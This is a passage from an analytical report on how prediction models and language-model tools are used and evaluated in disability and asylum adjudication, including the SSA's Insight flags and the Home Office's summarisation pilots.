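A model that never predicts a grant gets an F1 score of zero for grants, however high its accuracy. But F1 does not correct for the other problem in the table, that several of the models read text written after the decision. A judge who has decided to reject a claim sets out the facts with that result in mind, and may write that the claimant "failed to" prove something. A model can predict the outcome from such phrases without learning what makes a claim succeed. Computer scientists call this leakage. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that studies which "predict" a verdict from the final judgment provide no evidence that prediction works in the real world.

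Naili's model used everything in the judgment before the word that introduces the ruling, including the court's legal analysis, so its result of 83 per cent is not very impressive. Branting and co-authors used only the facts and contentions, and warned that drafters leave out irrelevant facts and often tailor the others to the conclusion. The motions they used and the Brazilian notices don't have this problem, because they predate the decisions.

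Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure how much prediction models rely on phrases that give away the result, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models read short summaries of the facts, which a language model had extracted from the judgments with instructions to leave out the outcome. The best classifier reached an average F1 of 0.62 across wins, losses and other outcomes, while law PhD students given the same summaries reached about 0.51. The researchers then had a language model review the 5,000 three-word phrases that the classifier used, and it flagged 200 that seemed to give away the result. A classifier trained on those 200 phrases alone still scored 0.56, better than the students.

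When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and trained the classifier again, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that old judgments remain usable if researchers audit them for leakage. This is somewhat optimistic, because deleting phrases does not bring back the facts that the judge left out, and it was hard to tell which phrases were leaks. A law professor and a PhD candidate who checked 30 of the phrases agreed on 73 per cent of them, and the language model matched the professor on barely half. One supposed leak, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which a claimant would state at the outset.

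A better remedy is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Medvedeva and co-authors in which models performed worse when given European Court of Human Rights documents that predated the judgment. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave seven general-purpose language models the facts sections of French decisions, without the rulings, and asked for the outcome. The models were right 30 to 41 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 32 per cent. They had not been trained on the court's earlier outcomes, so a purpose-built classifier might do better.

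An agency has the original case files, which outside researchers rarely get, so it can run a test that was not possible in most published studies. It can hide the outcomes of last month's cases and predict them from the papers as they stood before each decision.

### What the file leaves out

Even the complete file may not contain what the official knew. Anette C. M. Petersen did fieldwork among caseworkers in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe to find out whether artificial intelligence could improve decisions about people on welfare. The IT University of Copenhagen, where she was a PhD student, described the results in 2021. Caseworkers had to put each person in one of two "match groups". Group 2.2 was for people ready to work, and group 2.3 was for people who were not but could take part in other activities meant to bring them closer to a job.

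Most people fitted neither group. They were too ill to take a job but could not document their illness well enough for group 2.3, which one caseworker said required a person to be "almost dead". Caseworkers also faced political pressure to place more people in the ready-to-work group. They coped by inventing their own categories, such as "light", "heavy" and "hard" 2.2, which helped them choose suitable support. They kept these categories out of the official records.

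A model trained on those records would learn from a label that groups very different people together. The label "2.2" partly reflects a lack of medical papers, so treating it as "able to work" would produce wrong predictions for the people caseworkers needed advice about. More data of the same kind would not help. It would also be hard to identify the "heavy" cases from other entries, because caseworkers relied on things they noticed in the meeting, such as the smell of alcohol or how a person reacted to questions about health.

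The developers would have better data if caseworkers wrote everything down, but the caseworkers chose not to, partly because they believed people can change. They worried that predictions based on old records could keep someone stuck in their present circumstances. The research covers one municipality and does not report a test of a model, so it shows why prediction is likely to go wrong there but not how often it would.

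### Predicting awards to order a queue

Staff at the US Social Security Administration's appeals office and data scientists built a model that estimated the chance that a pending disability claim would end in an award, using only metadata from the case management systems. The agency generally moved claims with the highest estimated chances ahead in the queue, so that people likely to qualify would wait less. Glaze and colleagues report that the agency did not share the probabilities with adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. The office later extended the project to find claims that had been dismissed on procedural grounds but would otherwise have led to an award.

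The method, called naive Bayes, starts from the share of claims that succeed and adjusts for each characteristic of the case. Suppose that 3 per cent of claims succeed, so the odds of success are 3 to 97. If a characteristic is four times as common among successful claims as among the others, the odds become 12 to 97, a probability of about 11 per cent. A second characteristic with the same ratio makes them 48 to 97, or about 33 per cent. The method is "naive" because it treats the characteristics as independent. If two characteristics, such as a claimant's age and years of work, mostly carry the same information, the method counts it twice.

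Double counting of this kind may help explain why the SSA's model predicted too many awards. It marked about 10 per cent of cases as likely awards, while the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. Even if the marked cases included every successful claim, at least seven in ten marked cases would not have ended in a fully favourable decision.

Officials still found the model useful, which is plausible because ordering a queue requires much less accuracy than deciding a case. A claim moved forward by mistake gets an ordinary decision sooner, and the others wait slightly longer. If adjudicators had seen the same probability, it would have been misleading advice most of the time. Withholding it does not fully remove its influence, because adjudicators who know how the agency orders the queue can guess that the cases at the front look strong. A deserving claimant whose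 case resembles old refusals also waits longer.

The office also tried grouping similar pending cases into small batches, so that staff would not have to keep looking up the same rules. The same employees handled the cases, but in a different order. This seemed to save time and reduce the need to redo faulty cases, but the trial was short.

### Comparing officials

The appeals office also used its records to study its own system. It made heat maps, which were coloured tables showing how often each court or hearing office had cases sent back and why. It used these to decide where to review decisions and train staff. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts for applying the policy that usually, but not always, gave an acceptable result.

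Individual officials are harder to compare unless they all decide the same file, as in Mascini's experiment. In daily work, the closest substitute is to assign cases at random. Officials' caseloads are then alike on average, so a difference in grant rates that is too large to be chance must come from the officials. But chance can produce large differences. If two officials decide 100 cases each and grant 30 and 50 per cent, the underlying difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percentage points. Among dozens of officials, a few will look extreme by chance alone.

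Suppose official A grants 30 per cent of comparable cases and official B grants 50 per cent, and their caseloads are large enough that chance can be ignored. If both decided the same 100 cases, they would disagree on at least 20, even if B granted every case that A did. They could disagree on as many as 80 if none of A's 30 grants were among B's 50.

Two officials who each grant 40 per cent of the same cases may agree on every case or disagree on as many as 80 per cent of them. Disagreement reaches 80 per cent when each would refuse every case the other grants. In general, for grant rates p and q expressed as fractions, the share of cases on which they disagree lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

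Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, use limits of this kind to criticise earlier work on US immigration judges, including the well-known 2007 study "Refugee Roulette". They argue that "Refugee Roulette" inferred widespread disagreement from differences in grant rates, which do not measure disagreement, and did not properly allow for differences in the cases judges receive. Auerbach and Sobel compare each judge with randomly chosen colleagues who could have received the same cases, accounting for recorded case characteristics.

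Such characteristics can narrow the limits greatly. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants come from a country at war, and two judges each grant 38 of those 40 claims and 2 of the other 60. Both still grant 40 per cent overall, but can disagree on at most 4 cases in each group, or 8 in all instead of 80. For asylum applications filed between 2007 and 2014, Auerbach and Sobel find limited disparity and substantial potential agreement, both between judges and between courts.

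Their method is valid only if judges do not systematically receive stronger or weaker cases once the recorded characteristics are taken into account. This is difficult to check because court data rarely show how convincing an applicant's evidence was. Auerbach and Sobel also acknowledge that comparing judges with their peers cannot reveal a bias they all share.

Researchers can also look for differences between judges by predicting their rulings. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained several models, each on the child custody rulings of one French appeal judge, and a general model on rulings by many judges. The single-judge models reached F1 scores of up to 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much data. Models trained on one judge's rulings did not transfer well to other judges.

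This is good evidence that the general model misses something about who decides, but weaker evidence that it misses the judge's personal views, because a judge also sits in one region and may see a particular mix of families. The highest score also exaggerates the difference, because a judge who nearly always places children with the mother is easy to predict. Across all the rulings, children were placed with the mother in 67 per cent.

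### Unequal outcomes and unfair ones

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) takes the view that an applicant who would have succeeded before a different official has lost because of something unrelated to the claim. It classifies the influence of a judge's identity and experience as individual bias and the influence of politics as partisan bias. It also cites earlier research in which factors that should not matter predicted asylum decisions well.

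Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, reply that a difference is unfair only if no legitimate legal factor accounts for it. Decisions may differ because judges specialise, because conditions in a country change, or because officials are legally required to assess credibility for themselves. Refugee law also protects people on grounds that include religion, nationality and political opinion, which a standard fairness test would treat as irrelevant.

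The researchers applied three methods to 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. The first compared grant rates by recorded features and found large differences. Individual judges granted anywhere from none to all of their cases, and the overall rate rose from 2.5 per cent in 2000 to 40.1 per cent in 2012. The second, clustering, groups texts with similar vectors. It separated the decisions partly by outcome and by judge but showed no clear pattern by year, city or gender. The third, a classifier, relied most on the hearing date and much less on the legal grounds. The judge's identity alone predicted little.

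Barale and colleagues conclude that the methods give conflicting signals and cannot distinguish bias from lawful discretion. The conflict alone is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the methods measure different things. A judge who refuses everyone stands out in a comparison of grant rates but may hear too few cases to improve a classifier much. Their classifier was also not very informative. Using every recorded feature, including the reasons for the decision, it was right in 79.1 per cent of cases, while always predicting refusal would have been right in 72.9 per cent. A neural network given the full decisions reached 94.9 per cent, but those texts included the result.

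Their other, stronger objection is that none of the three methods can assess whether the reasons in a decision justify its outcome. The published decisions are also not a random sample, and the researchers found signs that the tribunal had not assigned cases at random. Claims by LGBTQIA+ people and minors went disproportionately to judges with low grant rates, and succeeded much more often before judges with high ones. The judges with low rates could have been biased against these claimants, or could have received weaker claims.

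Random assignment would rule out the second explanation. It would not settle the argument about discretion, because two officials can reach different results while both staying within the law. An agency with a duty to treat like cases alike still has good reason to examine a large difference between officials with comparable caseloads, even if a court would not overturn any single decision. Someone would then have to read the files, because grant rates do not show which official is closer to the right answer.

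Language models can help with some of the work of reading past decisions. *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a decision if the Danish Refugee Appeals Board had assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it had believed the applicant. Two experts in refugee law labelled 273 published decisions. They labelled 200 of these independently for the final test and disagreed about only four. The researchers tried 21 openly available models, each with 30 sets of instructions. The 15 best combinations of model and instructions had F1 scores between 84 and 95 per cent, and their majority vote was right in 96 per cent of the test cases.

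The study can legitimately use finished decisions because its purpose is to describe what the Board wrote. In 41.5 per cent of the decisions, the outcome did not match the credibility finding or the Board made no such finding. The Board can believe an applicant and still refuse asylum because it sees too little risk in the home country. Researchers who looked only at outcomes and treated every refusal as disbelief would misread a large part of the archive.

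Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that the models cannot simply replace experts. Each of the 15 combinations made at least one mistake that an expert called unacceptable, and models with similar scores often failed on different cases. The researchers suggest sending cases to a person when the models disagree.

Two of the researchers, the lawyer Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen of the University of Copenhagen and the engineer Thomas Moeslund of Aalborg University, lead a larger project that combines description and prediction. According to the University Post's *New AI model to transform how asylum cases are judged*, the project has 12 million kroner in funding over five years and access to more than 800,000 Danish, Norwegian and Swedish decisions. Many of these records include the questions put to applicants, their answers and the lawyers' arguments, so using them would avoid some of the weaknesses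 of studies based on published judgments. The project aims to expose hidden bias and to support lawyers and caseworkers with a model whose predictions they can inspect.

Gammeltoft-Hansen calls the pilot model world-leading at predicting asylum decisions, but the article gives no accuracy figure or baseline. He also says that bias is embedded throughout the data, so he does not think such a model should decide cases by itself. He thinks Danish decisions show no gender bias, but that religion can play a larger role. This effect could reflect prejudice, or it could reflect officials applying the Refugee Convention correctly, since converts may face real danger in one country and little in another.

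## Checking draft decisions for errors

The heat maps at the SSA's appeals office showed where decisions had already gone wrong. Staff in the same office also built Insight, a program that raises quality flags on individual decisions, often while there is still time to correct them. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it in 2015. Glaze and colleagues, who include a former deputy head of the appeals office, give a detailed account of the program, but some of them have a stake in it. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, is more critical.

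### From draft to alert

After a hearing at the SSA, the judge writes instructions for the decision, a decision writer turns them into a draft on a standard template, and the judge reviews the draft. The writer can check the draft with the Insight program before returning it to the judge. If the claimant appeals, an analyst in the appeals office can run the program on the issued decision before recommending whether to uphold it, change it or send it back.

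The program first extracts the judge's findings and reasons from the text, then retrieves the agency's records about the claimant and the case. It checks this combined information for about 30 quality issues, using fixed rules for some and trained classifiers for others. Finally, it shows the user any alerts, with links to the relevant policy.

One check that Glaze and colleagues mention is whether an age-related rule cited in a decision applies to the claimant. The SSA has guidelines that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" from a claimant's remaining capacity for work, age, education and work experience. They have long been more generous to people aged 50 to 54 than to younger people. Suppose that a claimant born on 20 August 1969 says she became unable to work in March 2017, and a judge decides her claim in May 2019. The draft grants it under a guideline for people aged 50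 to 54. The check would run as follows:

1. The program finds the guideline's number in the draft and looks up its age range, 50 to 54.
2. It retrieves the claimant's date of birth from the case records.
3. It calculates her age at the start and end of the period at issue, 47 and 49.
4. The two ranges do not overlap, so it shows an alert.

The program needs the case records because the draft may also misstate the claimant's age. The alert does not settle the claim, because she was three months short of 50 and SSA regulations prohibit adjudicators from applying the age categories mechanically to people within a few months of the next one. The judge might have to refuse the claim under the guideline for younger people, or might keep the grant and explain why the older category is appropriate.

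A fixed rule works here because birthdays and age ranges are exact. It would be much harder to write a rule that recognizes whether a paragraph explains why the judge rejected a doctor's opinion, because judges can word that explanation in many ways. A classifier suits that sort of problem better, if somebody has labelled enough examples.

Insight also calculates the deadline for requesting a review, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, and fills in the basic facts on the form analysts use for their notes. These clerical functions could save time even if nobody looked at the flags.

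### What the agency needed first

The law helps by fixing the order in which a decision on an adult's claim must deal with the issues. As the SSA Office of the Inspector General sets it out, the test has five steps:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the agency refuses the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment that has lasted or should last at least a year, or that is likely to cause death? If not, the agency refuses the claim.
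3. Does the impairment meet or equal one on the agency's list of serious conditions? If so, the agency grants the claim.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the agency refuses the claim.
5. Can the claimant do any other work, given his or her remaining capacity, age, education and experience? If not, the agency grants the claim.

The templates print a prompt for each step in the same order, so the program can predict where each finding will be. The fixed order also makes some contradictions easier to detect. For example, if a draft records a finding of severe depression at step 2 but includes no mental limitation in the claimant's capacity for work, the omission needs at least an explanation.

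The developers also needed examples of defective decisions. Analysts in the appeals office used to describe errors in free text on many different forms. The office replaced these with a single electronic form, based on its map of agency policy, that recorded why cases were sent back. The developers could use these records and other case data to pick out groups of old decisions that were likely to contain useful examples.

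Somebody who knew disability law had to label the data. Hiring rules restricted the office to attorneys, so it looked for attorneys with a background in statistics, computer science or similar fields and had them decide cases as well as develop tools. After its early requests for extra staff failed, the office freed up time by raising output from 94 cases per employee in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and it eventually assigned about 6 per cent of its staff to exploratory data projects. The SSA later spent millions of dollars turning Glaze's prototype into a system for thousands of users.

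According to Glaze and colleagues, users were also more likely to accept the flags because the office had already worked to clarify policy and train adjudicators. Without that work, users would have seen an alert as just one more opinion in an existing dispute.

### The agency's own studies

The appeals office began a voluntary pilot in January 2017, in which 46 analysts used Insight on 660 decisions. That August, it opened the program to all its analysts and adjudicators, and use was still voluntary. It then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. Analysts used Insight in 55 to 60 per cent of cases. Adjudicators, who act on the analysts' recommendations, used it in about 25 per cent.

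| Analysts' cases | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst for more work | 12.6 per cent | 21.5 per cent |
| Average processing time | 4.7 days shorter | – |

These differences are encouraging, but they may partly reflect which analysts chose to use the program. Suppose that adjudicators return 10 per cent of careful analysts' cases and 25 per cent of hurried analysts' cases, whether or not the analysts use Insight. The careful analysts handle 600 cases and use Insight in 500 of them, while the hurried ones handle 400 and use it in 100. Adjudicators would then return 75 of the 600 cases done with Insight, or 12.5 per cent, and 85 of the 400 done without it, or about 21 per cent. These rates are almost exactly what the office found.

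The groups with and without Insight may have differed in their cases as well as their analysts. Insight did not work on dismissals or partly favourable decisions, so if the study included these, they all fell into the group without Insight. The saving of 4.7 days also excludes the extra time that certain cases take, including those in which two appeals judges must sign. Two judges must sign whenever the office sends a case back, and an analyst who finds more errors will presumably recommend sending cases back more often. The study may therefore have left out some of the time that the program adds.

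The lower return rate suggests that most of the additional errors were real, since adjudicators would probably have sent back analyses full of mistaken criticisms. An automatic check also plausibly catches slips that a tired analyst misses. But the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from Insight. The office could have found out by first giving the program to a random half of its analysts.

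A separate study examined two of the program's roughly 30 flags and found a precision above 86 per cent. This is good for a tool whose users check each alert, but the study did not cover the other flags, and precision does not account for errors that the program misses. If a defect occurs in 200 drafts and the program flags 100 drafts, 86 of them correctly, the precision is 86 per cent, but 114 defective drafts pass without an alert.

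### The Inspector General's criticisms

By the time of the audit, the appeals office had stopped measuring Insight's performance because staff had to update the reports by hand. The hearing offices counted 6,636 uses between April and August 2018, including repeated checks of the same draft, and recorded which flags came up most. But they did not compare decisions written with and without the program or track whether the appeals office sent fewer of them back. In its published plan, the SSA had said that fewer cases would be sent back. In February 2019 the agency told the auditors that Insight could not guarantee this, because many other factors affect whether a case is sent back.

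The SSA Office of the Inspector General also surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. About 80 per cent of these users considered the flags accurate and 74 per cent found them useful, but 71 commented that flags were inaccurate or needed improvement, and 49 said they were not material. One user had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged. Another reported an alert about a claimant's capacity for work even though the decision followed the appeals office's feedback.

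The effect on speed depended on where people worked:

| Reported effect on processing time | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 75 | 7 |
| No change | 66 | 32 |
| Slower | 15 | 16 |
| Other answer | 48 | 15 |

One user's explanation was that Insight gives most of its feedback after the writer has finished the draft, so acting on it means rewriting part of the decision. An analyst in the appeals office, by contrast, only has to note the error. Spending longer on a draft could still save time overall if it prevented an appeal, but the agency had no figures on this.

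Despite these results, the SSA required decision writers in the hearing offices to use Insight for fully favourable decisions, which grant the whole claim, and planned to extend the requirement to refusals. It left use in the appeals office voluntary. One reason to start with grants is that most errors in them would otherwise go undetected, since a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal and the SSA reviewed only 1.6 per cent of the hearing offices' grants before payment in 2014 and 2015. But while the requirement covered only grants, the agency checked the reasoning in grants more systematically than in refusals.

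The auditors also found that the SSA's policy office, which is responsible for keeping disability policy consistent, had never reviewed the flags. Experts in the appeals office had written the flags, and other teams there had checked them. The appeals office has long experience with errors in decisions, but the flags could make its reading of an unclear policy the standard for every hearing office in the country.

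The Inspector General recommended that the SSA develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals, decide whether to make it mandatory for appeals analysts, and have the policy office review the flags. The agency agreed with each recommendation.

### Insight since the audit

Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and on cases sent back were still limited. In August 2024 Wyden and Crapo (2024), the two senior members of the Senate committee that oversees Social Security, asked the agency how it measured the success of Insight and similar tools, when it would stop using them, and how it had tested their effect on human decisions.

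The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) summarizes the agency's reply. The SSA tells staff to treat Insight's output as "a starting point" and holds them responsible for its accuracy. These instructions are sensible, but they do not answer the question about effects, and the summary contains no measurements. According to the report, both the hearing offices and the appeals office were still using Insight in April 2025. The report also lists help with writing decisions as a possible future use of generative AI at the agency. A language model's draft would probably follow the template and raise few flags, even if its reasoning were poor.

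The SSA is also trying quality flags in other systems. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a federal investment of about $2 million, begun in October 2024, is meant to help flag possible problems in the reasons for disability decisions. The investment covers several systems, including the agency's tool for medical records.

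Insight now provides data as well as advice. According to its entry in the federal data catalogue, the Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* (2020), the data is updated daily, and the information extracted from decisions can be used for predictive models, fraud detection and workload analysis. The data could help the agency find confusing policies, but it could also make officials wary, since a record of flags is easy to read as a record of their mistakes. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers who collect data on how staff work could promise not to use it in performance evaluations.

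In October 2026 the SSA announced that it had redesigned the documents for some fully favourable hearing decisions, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026). If the redesign changes the templates, Insight's developers will have to make sure it still locates each finding in its new place.

### Flags and discretion

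Insight's flags do not determine the result, because the program does not decide any part of a case or propose a particular correction. In the example of the claimant with severe depression, the judge could add a mental limitation, explain why none is needed, or reconsider whether the depression is severe, and these corrections could lead to different outcomes. An official also loses no lawful discretion when a program points out a misapplied rule, because that discretion does not cover errors such as using the wrong age for a claimant.

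This argument is weaker for flags about vague policies. If a policy allows two readings and the flag is based on one, officials will get an alert whenever they choose the other, and many will presumably stop choosing it. The lack of review by the policy office therefore affects officials' discretion as well as the flags' accuracy.

An official with little time will look at the flagged passages first and may assume that the rest are sound. But Insight checks the decision against the case records and does not weigh the medical evidence, as a judge must. If a judge overlooked an important hospital report but wrote a consistent refusal, Insight might flag nothing. Officials who spend their time on the 30 or so issues that Insight can check may also have less time for the evidence.

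A writer can also clear some alerts by adding a sentence, without anyone reconsidering the reasoning in the decision. In 2019 the SSA planned to count how often users changed a decision after an alert, which would include cosmetic changes as successes. Such changes are a particular risk when the decision writer sees the alert but the reasoning is the judge's. The writer can raise the problem with the judge, but repairing the wording is quicker. In the Inspector General's survey, eight people from the hearing offices commented that judges should use the program themselves.

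## Summarising case files and searching policy with language models

Insight checks a decision that somebody has already drafted. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has given its officials two tools for an earlier stage, when they are still learning about a case. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the applicant's home country. Both use a large language model to write new text. Neither recommends a decision, but an official may form a first impression of the case from that text and not notice what it leaves out.

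### From transcript to summary

An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). To summarise one, a program sends the model a prompt containing instructions and the transcript. The model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The summary is fluent and usually follows the transcript closely, but the program does not list the facts and check the summary against them unless the developers add that step.

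Suppose a man says in his interview that armed men came to his house in March. He was staying with his aunt, and his brother later told him that they had asked for him by name. Twenty pages on, in an answer about his schooling, he mentions that he used to hand out leaflets for an opposition party. A summary of this interview could contain three kinds of error:

- Invention: "Police officers came to his house." The man never called them police, but stories like his often involve the police, so the word is a likely one.
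- Reframing: "Men came to his house in March and asked for him by name." This is true, but most readers will assume that he was there. If he says elsewhere that he never saw the men, the official may think he has contradicted himself.
- Omission: the leaflets do not appear at all, because they came up in an answer about school.

The omission could be the most serious error, since persecution for political opinion is a ground for refugee status. It is also the hardest to notice. A summary that cuts a transcript from 15,000 words to 600 is meant to leave out 96 per cent of it, so a missing fact does not look like a mistake.

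If each sentence of the summary linked to the answer it came from, the official could, in a few seconds, catch the invented police officers and the misleading sentence about the visit. Links would not reveal the omission of the leaflets, because the summary has no sentence about them.

### From a question to a policy answer

Asylum Policy Search covers the Home Office's country policy notes and its answers to requests for information about particular countries. A search assistant of this kind typically first ranks passages of policy documents by their similarity to the official's question, as the similar-case tools described earlier do with cases. It then puts the closest passages and the question into a prompt, and a language model writes an answer from the passages.

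The model can make the same errors here as in a summary, and the selection of passages can cause further omissions. Suppose an official asks whether a woman can get protection from a violent husband in a certain country. The closest passages describe a law against domestic violence and a national helpline. Another part of the same note reports that rural police stations send complainants home, but it does not mention husbands or protection, so it ranks too low to be selected. The model writes that protection is available and cites the law and the helpline correctly, so an official who follows both links will not discover the omission.

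The links are still useful, because they take the official to the full note, with its date, its qualifications and the paragraph about the rural police. The Home Office says officials have to open the full document and cannot decide from the answer alone. The notes already condense many reports on a country, so an official who read only the answer would be relying on a summary of those notes.

The language model could also add its own biases to the text. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of bias and discrimination, particularly because the public does not know what data OpenAI trained the model on. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions.

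### The pilots of 2024

The Home Office tried each tool in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. It compared officials who had the tool with a group who did not. The pilot of the summaries had two eight-week phases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
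| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 32 per cent faster, which implies that the task took about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Officials with the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

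The officials logged all these times themselves. In the policy search pilot, those with the tool logged about five cases each, and those without it logged about seven. The second group may just have kept fuller records, but if so, the average times are less reliable than they look.

In the survey, 77 per cent of users said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Some of the 11 officials interviewed said that they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript its information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

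The policy search tool did give references. Users said it provided enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and 79 per cent of those surveyed were confident that its answers represented the policy notes accurately. Only 54 per cent said they would keep using it, and some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly.

The best-known figures from the pilots concern errors. Technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Six of the 26 surveyed users (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. The second phase brought only six survey replies, and the Home Office left them out.

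The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from each pilot and found similar quality with and without the tools. It did not publish the sample sizes. If reviewers had checked 50 decisions from each group and found half satisfactory, a difference of almost 20 percentage points could still have been due to chance. The reviews may not have been very reliable either. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett 2026), the report of the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, used later data from the same quality assurance system. The inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions were satisfactory, the Home Office's own analysis gave 62 per cent, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

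### What the pilots could not measure

Removing the bad summaries was a sensible way to protect applicants during a trial, but it means that the results on speed, quality and confidence apply only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. In ordinary use, officials would also receive the defective summaries, perhaps 9 per cent of the total, and the pilot did not measure how many of these they would notice. The Home Office could have tested this without risk to anyone by giving officials closed cases with summaries that contained known errors.

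The evidence on over-reliance is weaker still. None of the officials interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and experiments that vary the advice are a better test. The Home Office also reported that the summaries could not influence decisions because they do not replace any stage of the process. But a summary could still influence a decision by changing how officials carry out a stage, and officials who had one spent a third less time reviewing the transcript.

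The pilots were also too small to detect rare harms. If no harm appears in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Even if specialists had checked all 334 decisions made with summaries and found no harm, the rate could have been about 0.9 per cent, or 90 people in every 10,000. Harm to a small group, such as applicants who speak a rare dialect through an interpreter, would be harder to find. The Home Office compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but acknowledged that it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. It recommended fixing the limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

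### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office had introduced policy search in all its decision-making units by July 2025. Tuckett's inspectors reported that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Of the 252 officials who answered their survey that summer, 95 had used policy search and 142 had not used any AI tool. Of the 138 who rated the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used, about half were positive and 15 per cent negative. This question covered all AI tools together, so the answers are only a rough guide to policy search.

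The summaries became operational on 27 April 2026. Earlier that month, a member of Parliament had asked about the accuracy and error rates of the asylum tools. On 20 April the minister, Alex Norris, answered with the pilot figures, which by then were well over a year old.

The Home Office has released newer figures in reply to freedom of information requests. Its specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 summaries reviewed a second time because they had failed or been flagged, 30 failed the second review. Counting only those 30 as failures gives a rate of about 15 per cent. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent.

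The rates are not strictly comparable, because the specialists used a different standard. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for low relevance. In the pilot, summaries could be removed for missing information. The new rates may therefore understate serious omissions, unless specialists treat a summary with a large gap as useless. The figures are also incomplete, with 139 summaries passing, 45 failing and 19 unexplained.

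Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That figure assumes an estimated 70,000 cases, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The small percentage matters less than it seems to if the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random. The share of all summaries that would fail a first check is then probably between 17 and 28 per cent, however many there were. The more serious problem is that nobody screens the other summaries before officials read them.

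Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If they had used summaries in only a tenth of the estimated 70,000 cases, and 15 per cent of those summaries were unfit for use, they would have seen about 1,000 bad ones. Officials therefore either rarely notice the errors or rarely report them.

In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing policy search. By August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

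It is also unclear whether the tools have made the service faster. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. The summaries may not have caused these changes, since the number of people waiting for an initial decision had halved in the year to June and staffing or priorities may have changed. But the figures do not support the claim that the tools save an hour per case, which adds together the 23 and 37 minutes from two separate pilots.

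Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) describes an article in which the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. The chief inspector had also asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. OpenAI, whose model both tools use, plans to retire GPT-4 in January. Accounts differ on whether the tools run on GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o. If the Home Office changes the model, it will need new tests, because error rates measured on one model are a poor guide to another's.

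### Human control over what the official reads

The Home Office's main answer to its critics is that a person decides every claim. Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials cannot use the summariser to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. He added that regular quality checks assess whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim.

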